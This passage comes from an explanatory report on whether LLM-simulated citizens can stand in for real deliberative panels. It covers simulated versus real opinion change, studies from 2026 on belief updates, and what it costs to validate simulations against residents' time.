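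The simulated discussion also had little effect on the result. When the simulated citizens could not see one another's contributions, the final figures changed by at most 9 points. The comparison with the real panel puts the models at some disadvantage, because the real panel had expert presentations and moderators, while each simulated citizen had only five facts about the person it represented. But the company would need this kind of comparison, and few real deliberations are available for it.

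Matching people's starting opinions may be necessary for predicting how they change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found a significant difference between simulated and human changes of view unless the simulation began from realistic positions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that simulated deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation, because models neither start with nor develop the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation worthwhile. This argument applies more to current models than to a perfect simulation, which would have to reproduce that variety.

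Even with a perfect simulation, the company would have to decide which deliberation to simulate. Residents might reach one conclusion after hearing from doctors and another after hearing from people in the outlying districts.

Each check would also take a lot of residents' time. Two hundred residents who separately rate 200 cases provide 200 comparisons with the model. If the same residents spend three days discussing one plan, they influence one another, so the company gets only one result to compare with the model. The company would then have their considered view of that plan, and would need the simulation only for plans they had no time to discuss.
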